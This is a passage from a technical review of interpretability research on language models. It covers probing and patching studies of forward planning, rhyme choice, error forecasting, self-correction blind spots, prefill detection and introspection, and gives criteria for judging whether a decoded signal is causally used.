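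The result shows that models treat some directions differently from mixtures of them, but it doesn't establish that the plateaus come from error correction. They could reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones. A direction with a high $p$ also isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest $p$ found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

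Although the test concerns disturbed activations, it affects how to interpret interventions on wrong answers. If steering or patching has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or the change may have been too small to leave the plateau. Repeating the intervention at several strengths helps distinguish between these explanations.

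## Testing whether a model has settled on later words

The activations that produce the next token may also hold information about words several tokens further on. If a model begins a line of verse with its rhyme already chosen, an unexpected word in the middle could upset that choice as well as the next prediction. Showing that a model has settled on a later word takes evidence for three separate claims:

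- A probe or lens can decode the later word from the present state.
- The present state causes the model to write that word.
- The state also shapes the words in between, so that they lead to it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes it to write that word ("forward planning") and shapes the words before it ("backward planning"). After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, it planned forward. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it didn't plan backward.

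### What decoding can show

Many later words are easy to guess from context, so a probe can predict them even if the model hasn't settled on them. For example, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 needs only the last number to continue, yet a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead. The problem is worse when software always picks the most likely token, because the prompt then determines the whole continuation. A powerful enough probe could in principle work out any later word from a state that only records the prompt.

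Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, made an early attempt to measure how much a single residual-stream vector reveals about the tokens that follow, using GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Two of their methods were linear maps, one to the vocabulary and one to the last-layer vector at a later position. They also transplanted the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. If a vector from "Madison Square Garden is located in" makes the model write "New York City" there, the vector carried that information. In a variant, they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors that helped the model express the information in the transplanted vector.

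The trained prompt worked best, especially in the middle layers. Its best accuracy for tokens beyond the next one was just over 48%. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, scored 20.1% on the token after next. This baseline matters because the transplant runs also included the tokens in between, and "York" is a good guess after "New" even without any transplanted state. The method also worked best where the text was easiest to predict. For the token after next, accuracy rose from 26% where GPT-J was least confident in its next token to 95% where it was most confident.

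A bigram baseline controls for what the previous token predicts, but not for the topic. A stricter baseline would be a separate predictor that is given the whole text but not the model's activations. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) instead compares positions within the same text. A later position has all the context available at an earlier one, and more. If a probe decodes the coming word better at the earlier position, the context alone can't explain the difference.

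On ordinary text, their probes lost accuracy steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that uses only word frequency. But in rhyming couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, probes of the largest models identified it far more reliably at the line break than at the words that followed. Ma and Rui point out that attention could have gathered this information at the line break without any later computation using it. The Jacobian lens has a similar limitation because it averages effects over many contexts, so it doesn't establish whether the model uses the information in a particular one.

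Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe for a particular word. They train a network to compress groups of activations into a limited set of codes, then measure how much the code $Z_A$ for the states before the output reveals about the code $Z_B$ for later states:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

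If two codes are equally common before the output, and each always occurs with its own later code, the mutual information between the earlier and later codes is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. It is zero if the earlier and later codes are independent.

They applied the method to an artificial grammar, a path-finding task and natural text. When a task required looking ahead, the states before the output held information about tokens well beyond the next one. When only local syntax mattered, the information was concentrated near the next token. Training a model to predict several tokens at once made it only modestly less short-sighted. The states also held information about correct continuations that the model did not go on to write, so a later word can be decodable while other continuations are still possible. Mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't establish causation.

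### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even if a state helps the model write a later word, the model may have computed it for another reason. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help with later tokens, even though they are irrelevant to the next one. This uses capacity that could have helped predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that most help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. Recognising that a sentence is about New York, for example, helps predict both "New" and "York".

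To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the sum

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The terms with $j = i$ reward computations that help at the current position, while those with $j > i$ reward computations that help at later positions, even if they do nothing for the current one. "Myopic" training leaves out the terms with $j > i$, so the model can still attend to earlier positions but is not trained to prepare anything there for later use. If it performs about as well as a normally trained model, breadcrumbs are enough. Any shortfall in performance, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

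They first built a task in which pre-caching should pay off. At each position, the model reads a random number $x_n$ and usually just has to return it. With probability $p$, it has to return this sum instead:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

An efficient model computes the sine of each number as it arrives, although the current answer never needs it, and adds up the sines when a later answer requires them. A model that hasn't computed them in advance must compute ten sines at once. With $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never used ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). A normally trained two-layer transformer still reached a normalised loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the normally trained model computed the sines in advance.

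On natural text, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Pre-caching was no longer negligible in larger models such as Pythia 2.8B. A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model may still do some. The comparison also doesn't show which words a model prepares for, so later studies intervene on individual states.

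### How "accountant" leads to "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that the model hasn't written yet, so it is a compact test of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 descriptions of professions and objects to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One description was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

They traced the computation with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the logits. In the 14B model, the computation at "is" runs roughly as follows:

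1. The description activates features that represent accountants. They seem to be ordinary features for the concept, not special ones for planning.
2. These features activate others that promote "acc", the beginning of the word.
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. Other features, which detect that an article should come next, probably raise both "a" and "an". The contribution from step 3 tips the balance towards "an".

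Suppose "a" starts with a lead of 2 in the logits because it is more common, and the accountant features add 3 to "an". "An" then leads by 1 and receives 73% of the probability that the two articles share. Without the accountant features, it would receive 12%. In a weaker model, these features might add only 0.5, which would leave "an" at 18%, but multiplying their contribution by five would raise it to 62%. (All these numbers are invented.)

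The real interventions followed this pattern. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the 4B and 8B models. The interventions had almost no effect on nouns that take "a", for which the more common article is already correct. Multiplying random features didn't help.

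Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the accountant features promote "an" only directly, by pointing in a direction that the unembedding turns into "an". They froze all other features during the intervention, so that only this direct effect remained. The effect was much weaker, and multiplying the accountant features now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features. They also found similar planning features for the choice between "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog". The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is much less plausible for these sentences.

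All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a". Small models can get the later word right without using it to choose the earlier one. In the counting task, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb. The mechanism also isn't general. For Spanish nouns that take "el" or "la", the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

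Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of the same kind of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's states at the end of questions answered by one noun and questions answered by another, such as "eye" and "heart", and added 1.5 times this difference at a single token. The answers shifted towards the other noun, and the choice of "a" or "an" shifted with them. This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, because a model only has to change how often it uses each article.

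Steering could also change the article or verb first, and that word could then change the answer. One of Maar and colleagues' examples counts against this. Given a prompt saying that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, Gemma-3-27B normally answered "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt themselves, the model never continued with "1", so the new verb alone can't explain the new number. But this prompt's result is unusually strong. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced the target number only 9% of the time.

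### Where models keep the rhyme

A rhyming couplet can require planning over a whole line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Maar and colleagues' account, the model continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the newline token between the two lines. Suppressing them made the model choose other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often, and also changed the earlier words in the line ("His hunger was a powerful habit"). Injecting features for "green" made the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

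This supports all three claims, but it rests on a few examples in one closed model. Ma and Rui therefore looked for a rhyme plan at the newline in 14 open models. They paired first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched states from one run into the other. A patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with the other run's word. The table compares patching all layers at once at the last word with doing the same at the newline. It also shows whether probes decoded the rhyme clearly better at the newline than at the next token.

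| Model | Probe advantage at the newline | Success patching the last word | Success patching the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | not clear | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | not clear | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | 85% | 67% |

Probes find information about the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Gemma models, but patching the state there doesn't change the rhyme. Both methods succeeded only in Gemma-3-27B. Each patching figure comes from 100 samples from just five pairs of lines, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B's 67% and the other newline results, none above 7%, is much too large to be noise.

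In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the newline begins to change it. Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Passing only the changed information from the last word through these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole newline state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

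Maar and colleagues' steering experiments gave broadly similar results. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, while steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone can't explain the difference, since a 9B model relies on the newline and a 70B model apparently doesn't. Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't need the newline to rhyme. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the newline or the last word, and failed only when they blocked both.

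If changing the model's state at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in the second, that is weak evidence of planning. A model could generate most of the second line without planning a rhyme, then use the first line to choose one at the end, and the change would have the same effect. A stronger test is whether the words before the rhyme are chosen to lead up to it.

### Whether the rhyme shapes the line

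Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models mostly improvise rhymes, starting the second line of a couplet with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect that it is about to end direct attention back to the end of the first line and carry the rhyme's sound forward. When the researchers activated these features early, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

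At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time (the 14B model's normal rhyming rate was about 60%). To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the one the model wrote under steering. They steered the model towards the new rhyme again and let it complete both lines. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more often after that line than after the original. It did about equally well with both.

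Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model generate the ending again. Every model produced endings from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for normal lines.

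Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain their disagreement. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering remain in place, so the model can find the rhyme whatever the rest of the second line contains. Maar and colleagues' test removes both and can detect a slight bias towards the rhyme. But it may also detect meaning, because many words that rhyme with "night" relate to light or darkness, and a steering vector averaged over such words could bring in the theme along with the sound. Vectors from lines with matched topics would help separate the two. For now, the results suggest that Qwen3's lines are slightly biased towards the rhyme, but not that the model builds them around it.

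Models may also settle early on a sound rather than a word. When Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between rhyme families had a stronger effect.

Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over shorter distances. In a few of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". To test such features, they strengthened them in simple children's stories. This sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "a recurring dream" for a "dream" feature. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the preceding words to it.

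### Predicting a reply before it begins

Some researchers try to predict properties of a whole reply from the model's state at the end of the prompt. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues (2025) took successful predictions as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments, in which a model adds a sentence to a story to introduce a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer (1 is perfect).

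They then replaced the state at that token, at every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and most replies kept their original animal. The probe had therefore found information that had little influence on the choice from that position. This doesn't rule out an early decision, because the model could still use the same clues from the rest of the prompt at later tokens. But the words before the animal didn't seem chosen to fit it either. In a phrase like "a small, curious fox", the adjectives would suit many other animals.

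A model might also settle on a topic without settling on particular words. G. and Lindsey tested this by sampling fifty completions for each of eight open-ended prompts from a base model and its post-trained version. The post-trained model returned to the same topic much more consistently. When they prefilled its reply with text that departed from this topic, the entropy of its next predictions rose.

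The consistency alone doesn't show that the model settled on the topic before the first output token. If nearly every sample begins with the same few words, those words could set the topic. The rise in entropy is more informative because it shows that the model predicts less confidently once the text leaves its usual topic. But an off-topic opening is also surprising, and in the same researchers' other experiments, surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction. Comparing off-topic openings with equally surprising on-topic ones would separate these effects. Patching the state at the end of the prompt would test more directly whether the model had already settled on its topic by then.

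## Testing whether a model registers its own mistakes

Surprise doesn't show whether an answer is wrong. In the example about Australia's capital, the wrong answer, "Sydney", was less surprising than the right one, "Canberra". A token can also be unlikely because it is an unusual way to begin the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCIURus* that token probabilities mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" but begins half its replies with "Canberra" and half with "The". Its first token then has a surprise of 0.69 nats, even though every reply gives the same answer.

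Researchers who study answer errors therefore need labels from outside the model. They also need to keep four kinds of signal apart:

- A forecast is available before the answer. At "is", the activations may already indicate that the model will probably get the question wrong.
- An evaluation appears after the answer, when the model can attend to both the question and "Sydney".
- A behavioural signal affects what the model does next, such as whether it corrects itself.
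- A report is what the model writes when someone asks whether its answer was right.

Having one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a model can write "I may be wrong" after every answer, whether or not the answer is right.

### The procedure

1. Collect the model's answers and label each one right or wrong.
2. Train one probe at the end of the question and another just after the answer, and test both on new questions.
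3. Compare the probes with simpler predictors, including question length, the answer's token probabilities and the confidence the model states when asked.
4. Test the same probes on a different task without retraining them.
5. Patch or ablate the activations and see whether the model's judgements or corrections change.

A weak probe can have high accuracy if the model usually answers correctly, because always guessing "correct" would also score well. *LLM-Microscope* tests classifiers that use activations at the first output token to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct. For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer gives 78.5% accuracy, but always guessing "correct" would give 73.5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best layer gives 78.2%, compared with 56.7% for always guessing "correct". Asking a model how confident it is can also work better than probing its activations. For Llama 3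 8B, asking gave 78.9% accuracy, compared with 75.9% from activations.

Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, regardless of the share of right answers.

### Forecasts from the question alone

Activations at the end of a prompt can predict fairly well whether a model's answer will be correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, on 444 programming tasks, a linear probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

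These forecasts carry over to some new tasks but not others. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on general trivia questions, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems but not reliably from logic to maths. A probe may therefore learn what makes one kind of question hard instead of a general sign of error.

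Finding the step where a long solution goes wrong seems to be harder. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs. One did so even though about two thirds of its test cases came from solutions it had trained on.

Teplica and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty arises in a different part of the model from its answer. They trained probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 32 attempts, then erased key words from the question and restored activations one location at a time. In eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, the restorations that brought back the right answer mostly brought back the probe's confidence too. They conclude that the model's uncertainty arises in the same places as its answer. In one of the exceptions, a question about who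 owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer, also "Google", less likely.

### Arithmetic-error probes

Addition is a convenient test because researchers can calculate every correct answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so they focused on the hundreds digit, where most of its errors occurred.

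They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit. Ordinary linear probes failed because the model arranges digits roughly in a circle, with 9 next to 0. A circular probe projects the activation $x$ onto a plane and converts its angle into a digit:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1^\top x,\; w_2^\top x), \qquad \hat y = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

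An angle of 216 degrees, for example, gives the digit 6. In the upper layers, circular probes and small neural networks recovered both the model's digit and the correct digit more than 90% of the time on a dataset where half the model's answers were wrong.

A probe could find the correct sum by reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues checked layer 5, where probes could already recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct sum did badly there, so they don't seem to do the whole calculation. The researchers think it more plausible that these probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer, and don't claim that the model stores a clean copy of it.

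An error detector can compare the two predicted digits. If one probe predicts that the model will write 7 and the other predicts that the correct answer starts with 8, the detector flags an error. This detector and others, including a network trained directly on right and wrong answers, mostly exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The model may assign its digit a lower probability when it is about to make a mistake, so comparing the detectors with that probability would show how much they add.

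The detectors also worked on word problems that required only addition, with each step of the solution written as an equation. Without further training, they identified right and wrong steps with about 85% accuracy. Sun and colleagues then used one to decide when to ask the model to redo a step. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were real errors and 22 were correct. Even the most effective requests led the model to fix only 21 of the errors (11.8%), though it left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

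### Confidence just after the answer

A model can evaluate an answer more directly once it has written it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studies this using neuroscience's distinction between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, one signal both selects the answer and determines confidence in it. For a language model, that signal is token probability. If the software always picks the most likely token, the signal always favours the chosen answer. In a second-order account, a partly independent process evaluates the finished answer and can indicate that it is wrong.

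The paper argues that a first-order system therefore can't detect its own errors. This is slightly overstated, since a system could treat an answer with a probability of 0.2 as probably wrong. But it would have no basis for choosing a different answer, which self-correction requires.

The main experiment gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each one and stated its confidence. In a new prompt, it received its own answer, judged whether that answer was correct, and then answered the question again. The researchers trained linear probes on activations at the newline token immediately after the answer. This token comes before the instruction to verify, so its activations can't depend on that instruction.

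Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

Token log-probability and stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was correct about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. Adding stated confidence to log-probability raised the AUROC for predicting the model's later verdict from 0.668 to 0.832. Among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject (0.737), while log-probability did no better than chance (0.481). This supports the second-order account, but the verdict and the stated confidence are both the model's own assessments, so shared biases could explain their agreement.

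The table compares the probe at layer 30 with the best combination of behavioural measures, such as log-probability and stated confidence.

| What is predicted | Behavioural measures (AUROC) | Probe after the answer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The model's verdict, wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
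| Whether a changed answer becomes correct | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows show that a probe can largely predict the verdict from the newline activations before anyone asks for one, but not that it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well.

### Which errors the model can fix

The last row of the table covers 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of which became correct. Nothing in the model's visible behaviour predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did slightly better than chance, ranking a successful change above a failed one 61% of the time.

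The result was stronger in other settings. The AUROC was 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.862 for Gemma on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was between 0.813 and 0.858 when the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers that it hadn't written. In that case, Gemma may have been able to answer the question correctly, so the probe could partly measure whether the question was easy.

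Kumaran and colleagues addressed this possibility by adding a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer, and the newline probe still improved the predictions. They also report that the weights of the verdict probe and the knowledge probe were almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence, because perpendicular directions can still carry correlated information.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a small behavioural study of older models on maths problems, also found that better error detection did not always come with better correction. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and corrected 29%. These detection rates cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Comparing the models' detection fairly also requires knowing how often each one calls correct solutions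 wrong.

### What the interventions restored

To test whether the newline activations affect the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages. Gemma could then hardly distinguish right from wrong answers. Its sensitivity, $d'$, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means that its verdicts were unrelated to correctness. They then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time:

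| Restored position | Layer | $d'$ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | about 100% |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | 107% |

Restoring the tokens after the newline had no effect, although probes could decode the verdict there too.

The newline activations were enough to restore most error detection, but they were not necessary for it. Replacing them with an average in a normal run changed almost nothing, while replacing the activations at the answer's last token severely disrupted detection in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, replacing both lowered $d'$ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when only those at the last answer token were replaced. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping information.

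These experiments restored only the model's ability to judge an answer, not to correct it. It's also unclear whether the newline's activations carry a judgement that the answer is wrong or the answer itself, which later layers then evaluate. Patching in newline activations from another question with an equally doubtful answer would help distinguish these explanations.

The result is compatible with Teplica and colleagues' finding. They studied the model's confidence before it answers, which could come from the process of recalling the answer. The signal at the newline after the answer can also reflect how well the finished answer fits the question.

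### The self-correction blind spot

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at rejecting its own. But its own errors are, by definition, answers it found likely, so they may just be harder to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoids this problem by using the same error in both conditions. In one, the error appears in the user's message. In the other, it appears at the start of the model's reply, as a prefill, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

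$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A version of Llama 8B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer to simple questions 90.6% of the time when the user made the error and 46.2% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was $1 - 0.462/0.906 = 49\%$. The average blind spot of 14 models without such reasoning training was 64.5%.

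Appending the word "Wait" to the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in non-reasoning mode rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached in reasoning mode. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but usually didn't start to without the added word.

Tsui traces this to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in two large sets of reasoning traces contains between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

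Tsui also looked for the difference in the activations. Tsui computed a direction for conversational role by subtracting the average activation for errors in the user's message from the average for the same errors in the model's reply. Steering Llama and Qwen models towards the user's side of this direction generally increased self-correction, while steering along random directions mostly had little effect. The steering was applied at one layer and only at the last token of the error. Appending "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so appending it must work mainly in another way.

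A simpler explanation for part of the blind spot may be that the model has to write a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but can just stop when the error is in its own reply. Adding "Wait" makes stopping unlikely and suggests that something is wrong. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate conversational role from position in the exchange. Because every test item contains an error, the benchmark also doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

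Tsui wrote or selected the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it also doesn't measure how often models miss errors they made themselves. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Prefill detection in Llama-3.1-70B

If a model can tell that someone else wrote part of its reply, it might treat the errors in that part differently. G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can report a prefill (text that someone else wrote at the beginning of its reply). They told the model that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and asked it to answer a question and then say whether its reply had one.

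The experiment used pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". It then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's prompt with those of the other prompt in the pair.

This changed the verdict in both directions:

- When the model had chosen its own food, it correctly reported no prefill. After the cache of the haggis prompt replaced the original, it reported one. This worked for all eight topics at some point in the reply, and for five when the researchers made the replacement at the first generated token.
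- When the reply to the open question began with the prefill "Haggis is", the model reported a prefill. Replacing the cache with that of the haggis prompt suppressed the report. Across five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the other.

The replacement could flip the verdict even when it was made after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then, the model had processed every token of the answer and registered any surprise. The late replacement left all of that intact, so surprise during the answer can't determine the verdict by itself.

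G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict depends on the surprise representation that affects the model's output entropy. At each layer, they computed the attention output with the original cache and with the replacement cache. They then separated the difference between the two outputs into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part perpendicular to them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect of the replacement.

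The two results suggest separate mechanisms. One responds to surprising tokens as the model reads them and changes its confidence in what comes next. The other compares the reply with the prompt when the model is about to give a verdict. The timing is stronger evidence for this than the effect surviving the removal of the surprise and entropy directions. Those directions cover only a small part of the residual stream, so removing a random part of the same size might also have left the effect intact. Surprise could still contribute to the verdict in an ordinary run.

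G. and Lindsey interpret the second mechanism as a comparison with the topic that the model had intended to discuss. But the new cache also changes the representation of the question that later tokens attend to. If the user now seems to have asked about haggis, a reply about pizza looks out of place whatever the model intended. The model's own explanation doesn't show which interpretation is right. In one transcript, it justified a "prefilled" verdict by calling the opening "a bit more poetic than my usual tone", but the instructions had suggested style as a clue.

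### Introspection experiments with prefills

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used prefills in a related test of Claude models. In one example described in a LessWrong post on the work, the researchers prefilled a reply with the out-of-place word "bread", and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When they added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the prefill, the model accepted the word as intentional.

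In Claude Opus 4.1, adding such vectors before the prefill made the model apologise for the word less often, but adding them after the prefill did not. The later placement serves as a control, because a vector that simply made the model think about bread might have reduced apologies in either place. Whether the model apologises seems to depend on what it represented before the word appeared.

The Llama result fits this, although the researchers could make their change much later. They changed the cached prompt, which comes before the reply, and the model used it when giving the verdict. Lindsey's method is closer to a test of intention because it adds a concept without replacing the question. But an earlier trace of "bread" could make the word seem relevant to the conversation rather than planned.

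Both experiments test whether a model recognises a reply as its own, not whether it recognises a mistake. A prefilled sentence can be true, and a model can correctly identify a false sentence as one it wrote.

A model's denial is also weak evidence that its activations hold no signal. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had added a concept to its earlier activations, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with a 0.6% increase in false positives. In similar tests for *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false positives. Detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant they had been trained to be.

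## Judging whether a signal is part of the model's processing

In the rhyming experiments, probes detected the upcoming rhyme at the line break in several models, but changing the activations there changed the rhyme in only one. Saying that a model "represents the rhyme" can therefore mean several things, and the claim that the model uses this information to choose the rhyme needs much more evidence than the claim that a probe can detect it.

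### Five questions

The table lists five questions about a proposed signal, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Question | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Can we decode the signal? | Fit a probe and score it on new documents | It does no better than a probe fitted to shuffled labels |
| Does it beat simpler explanations? | Predict the same quantity from word identity, frequency, position and output probabilities, then add the probe | The probe adds almost nothing |
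| Does changing it change the output in proportion? | Add and remove the signal at several strengths, and do the same with random directions of equal length | The output doesn't respond, or responds as much to the random directions |
| Does this hold within the model's own range? | Record the signal's values on ordinary text and stay within them | The effect appears only at values the model never produces |
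| Do we know what computes it and what reads it? | Disable the proposed source, then the proposed reader | The signal survives without the source, or the effect survives without the reader |

A signal that a probe fails to find may still matter, because the probe may be too simple to detect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens for the objects changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but patching the tokens no longer affected the answer.

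Decoding can also succeed at almost every layer, in which case probe accuracy can't show where the signal has a causal effect. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a probe for a vision–language distinction was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found the causal effect concentrated around layer 5.

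The second question is what else could produce the same score. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories but may only detect particular words, since most words usually belong to one category. Barez and colleagues point out that a very flexible probe can even reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

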